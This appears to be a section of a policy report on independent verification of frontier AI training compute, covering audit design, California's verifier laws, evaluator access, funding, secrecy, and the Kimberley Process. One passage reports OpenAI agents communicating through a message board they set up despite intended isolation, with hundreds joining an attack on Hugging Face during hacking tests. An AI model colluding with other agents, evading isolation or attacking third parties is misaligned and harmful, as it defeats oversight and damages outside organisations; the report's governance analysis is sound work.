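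### Few verifiers and few clients

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms produced 340 reports between them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and probably no more than a handful of organisations could check their training runs. Each part of the Gujarat system would need changes to work in a market that small.

Random assignment is less effective when few verifiers are eligible. Suppose there are six developers and four competent verifiers, and each verifier has a conflict of interest, such as a consulting contract, with half of the developers. On average, each developer has two possible verifiers. Drawing one at random still prevents the developer from choosing, but the developer can prepare for both, and each verifier can expect to be assigned to the same few companies repeatedly.

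A compute verifier also needs more time to get to know a client than a pollution auditor does. A pollution auditor visits a plant for about a day, three times a year. A compute verifier has to understand the company's job logs, its network and how its training software saves its state. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year. The supply-chain results are a reason to change the individual auditors more often than the firm. A scheme could assign a firm for three years and replace a third of its team each year, which would keep some experienced people on every audit.

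Back-checks need a different design for compute verifiers, who might each issue only one report a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies results at ten plants has an 89% chance that at least one of them is checked. At the same rate, a compute verifier who files one false report a year for five years has a 33% chance of escaping every back-check.

A second verifier should repeat a small part of every audit. For the imagined run on 50,000 chips, checking 100 short segments took 120,000 chip-hours. A second verifier could repeat 20 of those checks in a day on 1,000 chips, which would expose a first verifier who had invented or skipped a good share of them. The second verifier should also recount some of the hardware, because repeating the checks would not reveal a false list of chips that both verifiers had accepted. In Gujarat, the back-checkers were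 certified for a different class of plant and could never compete for the audits they were checking. University laboratories that take no work from developers could do the back-checks for AI audits.

An accuracy bonus requires a true answer to compare with, which re-running a segment of the training run provides. Whether an experiment counts as safety research is a judgement, and a bonus for agreeing with the second verifier could teach the first to guess the second's opinion. Duflo and colleagues mention another test from economic theory, in which the employer secretly changes the thing to be measured and checks whether the auditor reports the change. A compute scheme could do this by giving applicant verifiers a year of artificial job logs that contain a hidden training run.

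A small market may improve audits, because a well-known verifier has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that it can, but add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to stay reliable.

### California's rules for verifiers

A new California law, SB 813, governs who may call themselves an approved AI verifier. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

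By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designating verifiers and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California may have no approved verifiers until well into 2028.

The agency has to consider whether an applicant is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from such a company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, so a company cannot pay only for a good report. The company can still choose its verifier and switch to another next time, which gives the verifier an incentive to report favorably. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive.

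The law changes little for developers. They do not have to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard developed under the law does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that a verifier carried out an audit under such a standard is relevant but does not settle the case.

The first version was much closer to a certification regime. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. They would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write both minimum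 and more demanding standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped all of these provisions.

Without the legal presumption, developers have less reason to seek an audit. But offering that presumption while letting developers choose their own certifier would have been dangerous, because the most lenient certifier could have sold protection from lawsuits. A future scheme that offers legal benefits should first take the choice of verifier away from the developer.

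The final law also gives civil society a smaller role than the original name implied. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Consumer, labour and civil-society organisations appear only in a list of those the agency consults "as appropriate".

A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more generally (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, where anyone can report misconduct. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12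 months. Those bans would have been a stronger protection, but they would have excluded many of the people who know how frontier training works, because most of them learned it at a developer.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that running such a registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version of the bill.

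Neither law sets up compute certification. California developers don't have to report a run's compute, so an audit of that figure would probably not be a covered audit, though an audit of how a developer decides whether it has crossed the state's compute threshold might be. A designated verifier will have shown that it can assess what a model might do, which takes different skills from reconciling chip-hours or inspecting a data centre. A compute scheme could use California's designation to screen applicants for independence, then test their technical ability itself.

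### How outside evaluators work in late 2026

The federal approach relies on promises. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September sets out four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

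Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord's text says that turning the steps into law may make sense later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, with January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards for the audits.

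Endorsing outside auditors was a change for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If a federal body decides which verifiers to admit, this distrust could influence its choice as much as their technical record.

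The evaluators' current work is the closest existing example of outsiders examining frontier developers from the inside, and it shows where a compute verifier is likely to have trouble. Neither that work nor the accord includes checking a run's compute.

#### Time and access

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement would change this.

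Compute verifiers have an advantage over evaluators because they can check many parts of a training run during the months it lasts, whereas evaluators have to finish before a model's release, when the company is in a hurry. The contract would need to guarantee the verifier access from the start of the run, because a verifier that arrived in the last week would face the same pressure as SecureBio.

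In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the first arrangement of its kind and notes that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised on 12 September to expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

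For compute accounting, working inside the company would help, because someone who sees the job scheduler every day is far more likely to notice 5,000 chips on an unlisted project than someone who receives a spreadsheet each quarter. But that closeness also makes it harder to stay neutral. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. An embedded verifier should at least have no other contract with the developer, and someone outside the company should repeat part of the verifier's work.

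#### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. Two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack.

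METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models. It needed the credits because the evidence included about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A compute verifier could be in a similar position if it had to re-run training segments on chips borrowed from the developer.

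OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. It set the dates that METR could examine, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the omissions noted in the report.

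The inquiry was still worthwhile. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. In its first drafts, METR questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and listed what was missing, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a broader set of transcripts. METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that no payment rule would remove. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It writes that this affected its decisions on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

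A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents. That standard is fair for an inquiry after an accident. A certification scheme can partly meet it by contract if every member agrees in advance to the scope, the access and the limits on redaction.

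#### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. All three said the dismissals would frighten colleagues who worked with outsiders.

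OpenAI rejects this account. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company did not say publicly what the researchers had done. KJZZ reports that OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators.

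Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. On either account, a verifier's work suffers if the engineers who answer its questions don't know what they may tell it. A scheme could require each developer to name its contact staff and to agree with the verifier in writing on what those staff may share. It could also require the developer to notify the scheme before removing a contact person and to give its reasons in confidence. AB 1405 would not protect these staff, because its ban on retaliating against whistleblowers applies to auditors and their own employees.

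### Who should pay

Developers can pay their verifiers directly, or the money can come from a common fund, a government or donors. The source of the money matters less than who chooses the verifier and who can refuse it access.

| Model | Who chooses the verifier | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays, as SB 813 allows | Developer | Developer | The verifier wants to be hired again |
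| No fee, as in METR's inquiry | Developer, by granting access | The verifier's other funders, with some free services from the developer | The verifier wants to be invited again |
| Common fund, as in Gujarat | An independent body | All members, or an outside funder | Companies may leave if membership is voluntary |
| Public appointment | Government | Taxpayers | Small budgets and political pressure |

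Europe has gone furthest with public appointment. Stan notes that it named 60 independent experts in June, whereas an American inquiry relied on the company's credits. Companies cannot dismiss such experts. But 60 people advising on all of general-purpose AI could not follow several training runs for months, so they are better suited to judging a verifier's report than to doing the verification.

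The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) is the most developed American proposal for a common fund. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The plan would adopt two of the four changes from Gujarat, central payment and assignment by an outside body. To get closer to the Gujarat result, the clearinghouse should also pay for back-checks.

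The weak point is that the scheme is opt-in, so a developer that expects a strict auditor can stay out, or leave after a bad report and hire its own. Gujarat's plants had no such choice, since the state could close a plant that submitted no audit. A private scheme can partly make up for lacking that power by refusing to certify any developer that rejects its assigned verifier, but this works only if developers need the certificate.

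The proposed clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure because it would be under direct government oversight. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and cites this as a reason for Congress to secure their role in overseeing private auditors. An administration that distrusted certain evaluators could refuse to accredit them or steer assignments to firms it preferred. Drawing verifiers by lot under a published procedure would at least make such steering visible.

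A compute scheme should base its fees on revenue, which financial auditors already check. Charging by the number of chips would also make larger companies pay more for the extra checking they need, but it would reward a developer for leaving chips off its list. Members should pay into the fund several years in advance, so that a developer cannot punish an unwelcome finding by withholding payment. New York's attorney general used a milder form of this idea in 2008, when credit rating agencies agreed to be paid upfront for their ratings.

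The fund would have to buy computing time as well as pay salaries, so that verifiers don't have to borrow chips from the companies they check. The fund would also need an owner. If the six companies that signed the White House accord paid all the fees and held most of the seats on the board, the industry as a whole could still choose its verifiers, even though no single developer could choose its own.

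## What is published and what stays secret

Even a verifier that no developer chose or paid will learn information it is not allowed to disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes compute and training information among its examples of what the company cannot publish because it is commercially sensitive. A scheme that certifies training compute would therefore certify a number that at least one leading developer wants to keep secret.

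### Who sees what

A verified training run leaves four kinds of record, and a scheme has to decide who may read each.

| Record | Likely readers | Reason to restrict it | Cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs, checkpoints, code and data | Developer; verifier under supervision | Rivals could copy the model or its training methods | They cannot repeat the check |
| Verifier's full findings | Developer, verifier, the panel that grants the certificate, perhaps a regulator | Exact figures reveal efficiency and future plans | They cannot judge the evidence |
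| Public report | Everyone, after the developer removes confidential passages | Same as above | They cannot tell how much the missing passages matter |
| Certificate | Everyone | None, but it is short | They learn the result and not how sure the verifier was |

A rival can combine an exact compute total with other facts to infer details that the developer did not publish. If the 50,000 chips in the earlier example were H100s, at peak speed they would have done 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the developer publishes the true total of 1.7 × 10^26, a rival can work out that utilisation was 40%, which shows how good the training software is. A rival who also knows the number of parameters can estimate how much data the developer used. A published range of 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would leave utilisation anywhere between 23% and 70%, which is of little use to a rival. But outsiders could not then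 redo the calculation or tell whether this run was twice the size of the last one.

Developers have less reason to ask for secrecy about the checks themselves. The scheme can publish that the verifier will re-run 100 random segments, and the resulting chance of detection, because a developer who cheats still can't predict which segments will be chosen. But the settings of a workload classifier should stay secret, because a developer could use them to disguise a job.

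Anthropic's agreements with its evaluators already treat access and the right to publish separately. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may criticise publicly. The highest level adds access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have this level of access, with company hardware and office space, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

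A compute verifier could not do all of its job on those terms. It needs the architecture to calculate the model-based estimate and re-run training segments, and some record of customer use to confirm that chips were serving customers. NDTV also cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks. A scheme would do better to settle these terms once for all members than to leave each verifier to negotiate them with the company it will inspect.

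### Public reports without verification

The Hiroshima AI Process shows what companies publish when they choose how much detail to give. The G7 governments started it in 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published voluntary reports from companies that develop or use advanced AI. The original form had 39 questions in seven areas, such as risk evaluation, security and the labelling of AI-generated content, but none of the areas was training compute.

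*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, examines the framework's first reporting cycle. It draws on all 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with some of the framework's designers, company staff and civil-society representatives. Researchers were the largest group among the survey respondents who gave an affiliation. Nine reports came from Japanese organisations, seven from American ones, and the other eight from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. The organisations included developers of large models, telephone companies and consultants. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

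The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third linked heavily to other documents, which a company can change after submitting the report.

The answers were also hard to check. Most were general, and most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Some of the model developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than others, although they had the staff to answer fully, and pointed to their own policy documents instead. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the form, because many of its questions were about whether a company did something, not how.

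The OECD launched a shorter form for the second reporting cycle in May 2026, and more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* says that 25 companies reported in the first year, and that the new form has more closed questions and separate questions for developers and for companies that use their models. The OECD has since started a series of articles on the new submissions with *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*. Closed questions should make the answers easier to compare, but ticking a box takes as little effort as writing a vague paragraph.

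Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report identify which parts an independent auditor has checked, with the auditor's name, the date and the findings. They also suggest a plain summary for general readers and a technical annex for experts. Both ideas would suit compute reports, where the main claim is a number. The form could have fixed fields for the range of the total, the method of estimation, the share of chip-hours that the verifier could not explain, and any sites the verifier did not visit. Each field would be followed by the name of whoever checked it, or the word "unaudited".

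### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR saw a great deal of information in its review of Anthropic, little of which reached the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the information they had, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures in many areas, staff surveys, records of the company's spending on running AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

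METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team attributed most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Even perfect certificates for every Anthropic training run would therefore not have revealed the speed-up, which was METR's most important finding.

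METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not overrule the redactions, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

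METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about it, and their view of what might slow future progress changed several times as they received more detail. Another competent team could have reached 1.5 from the same data.

Compute checks usually leave less room for opinion. Two verifiers who re-run the same training segment should agree on whether the result matches the developer's checkpoint within a set margin. If readers know what was tested and how often, they lose much less from redaction here than when a finding depends on judgement, such as whether an experiment was safety research.

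Readers can also consider whether a published finding is awkward for the company that controlled the redactions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

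Anthropic let METR publish that criticism, which is some evidence, though not proof, that it did not use its redactions to hide bad news. It is not proof because only METR and Anthropic know whether the missing evidence would have reflected worse on Anthropic. The two versions of the August report also show how a company can mislead readers without writing anything false. A developer whose estimate is 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a margin of 30%, could truthfully report an estimate below 10^26. A certificate should give the margin, or at least disclose that the threshold falls within it.

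The number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how much it leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a February 2026 risk report that contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. That report still relied heavily on unpublished evaluations, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Anthropic's practice was better in 2025, when it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A compute verifier with both versions could state whether the public one gives a fair picture.

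Ajeya Cotra of METR wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists will have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. Published evidence makes it easier to spot an evaluator that is too friendly to its client. It also lets companies learn safety methods from one another, which they rarely do in private.

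Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that they keep a roadmap from rivals, whose faster progress would increase the risks METR is worried about. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he calls the decision a trade-off that the company is still assessing. His argument is strong for the research methods behind a speed-up but much weaker for a rounded compute total, from which a rival could estimate how much a developer spent on a model but not learn how to build it.

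### Does better checking always expose more?

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in War on the Rocks that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley imagines the United States and China promising to declare every training run above a threshold. To verify this, each side needs data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are, so the inspected side restricts access. This leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose still more, so the inspected side becomes more reluctant.

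How bad this gets depends on the technology. Missile silos stay in one place and are fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Daley places data centres between the two, because they are large and visible but do many kinds of work.

Daley is writing about rival governments. Companies under the same legal system can sue a verifier that leaks, so they have more reason than rival governments to give it access. They still have secrets worth protecting, and there are three obvious ways to give the public some assurance without publishing them.

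#### Confidential review

A verifier can read everything and publish only its conclusion. This keeps the developer's secrets from the public but makes the verifier a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen an access key for public AI models, and that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has increased its spending on security. A verifier that held checkpoints from several frontier developers would attract far more capable attackers. It should therefore examine checkpoints at the developer's site and take away only results.

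Even those results can reveal more over time, as better AI systems extract more from stored data. Daley wants inspection channels to have "filterability", meaning that the equipment and procedures would separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole verification regime could do so against a hostile state.

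#### Aggregate figures

Even if a company publishes only totals and percentages, a series of them can reveal its schedule. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100-class chips reports every two weeks what share of them is training large models, and the share rises from 20% to 60%, then falls back 12 weeks later. A rival would conclude that a new run had used about 40,000 chips and, assuming 40% utilisation, about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It would also know roughly when to expect a new model.

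A yearly average, published six months late, would hide the dates of the run. The run would raise that average by about nine percentage points, which other changes could easily disguise. But outsiders would hear about the run long after it ended, when the warning was of little use. Rounding does less harm than delay, because the verifier can still check the exact figures and only the public sees the rounded ones. One compromise is to send exact figures promptly to the verifier and a regulator, and publish rounded figures each quarter.

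#### Cryptographic proofs and special hardware

A cryptographic proof could show that a run stayed under a limit while revealing almost nothing else about it. A separate proof for each run would still reveal that the run took place, so a scheme might instead use one proof for all of a company's runs in a quarter. Developers cannot yet produce such proofs for large training runs. Daley adds that a proof cannot settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable, or who should decide when the evidence is ambiguous. A proof also does not stop observers from drawing conclusions from satellite images, power use and job advertisements.

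The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and lists hardware that could reduce it. Confidential computing would let the developer and the verifier run an agreed program and see only its result, though a determined state could probably break the protection in some cases. Tamper-detecting meters can report energy use and communication between chips, but not what the chips are computing. Expert estimates of what it would take to develop mechanisms strong enough to use between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

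These methods weaken Daley's argument when a certificate covers one declared run, because the verifier can re-run segments of the run in a sealed machine and release only a yes or no. They help much less with a certificate that no undeclared run took place, which requires a full account of the developer's chips. Outsiders would value that certificate most, but it also requires the developer to expose the most. To prevent endless demands for more access, the scheme should specify in its standard, before the first audit, how much unexplained compute is allowed.

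### Military and classified computing

Some of a company's chips may be doing work that the verifier has no legal right to see. Daley points out that one cluster can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A full audit would reveal which facilities support national security and how much capacity they have. A government is unlikely to let a private scheme publish that information or a foreign verifier learn it.

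Leaving out these chips limits what the verifier can certify. If 10,000 of the company's 100,000 chips are used for classified work, they could complete about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for a run above the American thresholds. Even if the verifier accounted for every hour of the other 90,000, it could not rule out that the company had done such a run. A company could also describe an ordinary commercial run as classified to keep the verifier from examining it.

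Physical separation would make the second problem easier to manage. If classified work took place only in separate buildings, the verifier could count the chips that entered and left without seeing how they were used inside. Someone other than the company would have to confirm that the work was really classified, most plausibly an official with a security clearance. But the official's government is the customer and may want the work to stay hidden. For sensitive tests of verification methods, Daley proposes a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts who publish their conclusions and uncertainty but not their methods. A similar panel could confirm that the work was classified, though outsiders would still have to trust it.

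In some cases even the number of excluded chips will be secret, or a government order will forbid the company to admit that the work exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has raised this problem about audits of technology companies. In such cases the scheme could certify individual declared runs, but not the company's total compute. Every certificate should carry the same sentence excluding classified work, whether or not the company does any, so that the sentence doesn't reveal which companies do.

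## How the Kimberley Process certified diamonds

Buyers may think a certificate covers more than it does, even when a scheme prints the same exclusion on every certificate. Those involved in the Kimberley Process, which has certified rough diamonds since 2003, have argued about this for most of its existence.

In the late 1990s, rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries paid for wars partly by selling diamonds. According to Binzel, Fehr and Link's *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace* (2024), the UN Security Council first tried to stop this trade in 1998 by banning Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate. Two years later it imposed similar sanctions on Sierra Leone, but the rebels smuggled their stones through neighbouring countries that required no certificate of origin. A workable scheme therefore had to include nearly every country that mined or traded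 diamonds. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries (the EU counts as one), according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026).

### From the mine to the import check

The scheme's core document (Kimberley Process, 2017, including amendments from 2013) defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict against legitimate governments. It ties the term to UN resolutions about such conflicts. The document is not a treaty, so each participant has to write the rules into its own law.

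The Kimberley Process core document encourages, but does not require, a government such as Sierra Leone's to license the people who dig for diamonds in river beds and every dealer who later handles the stones, and to make dealers keep sales records for five years. The first compulsory check comes when an exporter takes a parcel of stones to the government's exporting authority and declares that it contains no conflict diamonds. The authority validates a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate that lists the exporter, the importer, the weight in carats and the value in dollars. The stones then travel in a sealed, tamper-evident container.

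Suppose the parcel goes to Belgium. Officials there must ask for the certificate, confirm to Sierra Leone that the shipment arrived, and make sure the original certificate stays available for three years. The core document only encourages them to open the container and compare the stones with the certificate. If a Belgian dealer mixes the stones with others from Angola and exports the mixture, the new certificate doesn't have to name a country of origin. The scheme doesn't apply to cut and polished stones.

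An official can weigh a diamond but can't tell by looking at it whether a rebel or a licensed miner dug it up. The Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on a way to determine a stone's origin, so the scheme relies on administrative controls. Criminals can forge the paperwork, and the Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

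Trade statistics offer a partial check. Participants publish import and export figures every quarter and production figures twice a year. If a country mines 1 million carats and exports 1.3 million as its own, the other 300,000 probably came from somewhere else. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of the Congo, which could not prove the origin of its exports, and readmitted it in 2007. The method resembles compute accounting and has the same weakness. An official can hide smuggled stones by overstating the output of a licensed mine, just as a developer can hide a training run by overstating the chip-hours it used for customers.

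### Membership, decisions and reviews

Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026) puts participants' share of world production at 99.8%, so a country that stays out loses almost the entire legal market. *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2022), a statistical study, found that the value of trade between two countries rises when both belong to the scheme, regardless of the exporter's level of economic development.

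Participants decide by consensus, under a chair that usually passes to another country each year. If they cannot agree, the chair holds consultations. The core document does not provide for a vote if those fail, so any government can block a rule change or protect an ally.

Companies and civil-society groups take part as observers, but only governments make decisions. The World Diamond Council represents the industry, and the KP Civil Society Coalition represents non-governmental organisations. Both attend the yearly plenary meeting, monitor how the scheme works and contribute expertise.

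Governments also review one another. Each reports on how it applies the rules, and the plenary can send other participants on a review mission if there are credible signs of serious non-compliance. The country concerned must consent to the mission and to its size, members and terms, so it can refuse a review. Gujarat's polluting plants, by contrast, could choose their auditors under the old system but could not refuse an audit. The mission's report goes on a restricted part of the website, and under the core document, participants and observers should keep compliance matters strictly confidential. A civil-society group may therefore learn of a problem that it is not supposed to describe in public.

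### What the 1% figure measures

Defenders often say that conflict diamonds have fallen below 1% of the trade. Susan Shabangu, then South Africa's mineral resources minister, said so about ten years after the scheme began. Mining Weekly's *More than 99% of diamond trade is conflict-free* compares Shabangu's figure with a Kimberley Process estimate of nearly 15% for the 1990s. But that estimate covered "unaccounted" diamonds, which could include stolen or untaxed stones as well as those sold by rebels. Some of the apparent fall may therefore come from counting different things.

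Other defenders give lower numbers. In Mining Weekly's *Bloody diamonds entering the market now only 0.2% of global supply*, Ernie Blom, president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, put conflict diamonds at less than 0.2% of global turnover. The scheme's website puts them at less than 0.1% of world production and attributes the figure to its own and UN estimates, but shows no calculation. World production recently fell below 99 million carats, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). At that level, 0.1% is about 99,000 carats a year and 1% is about 990,000.

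Any count of conflict diamonds depends heavily on the definition. The scheme has officially recognised them in only two situations, in Côte d'Ivoire during the second half of the 2000s and in the Central African Republic from 2013 to 2024, so a count based on official labels would now come to zero. These dates come from *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance*, an analysis that the Belgian research group IPIS published with the KP Civil Society Coalition and two other organisations.

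Russia produces nearly a third of the world's diamonds, and the state owns 33% of the mining company Alrosa, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*. If the definition of conflict diamonds covered stones that help a government pay for a war of aggression, the official share of conflict diamonds could rise from under 0.1% to nearly a third without any change in the trade.

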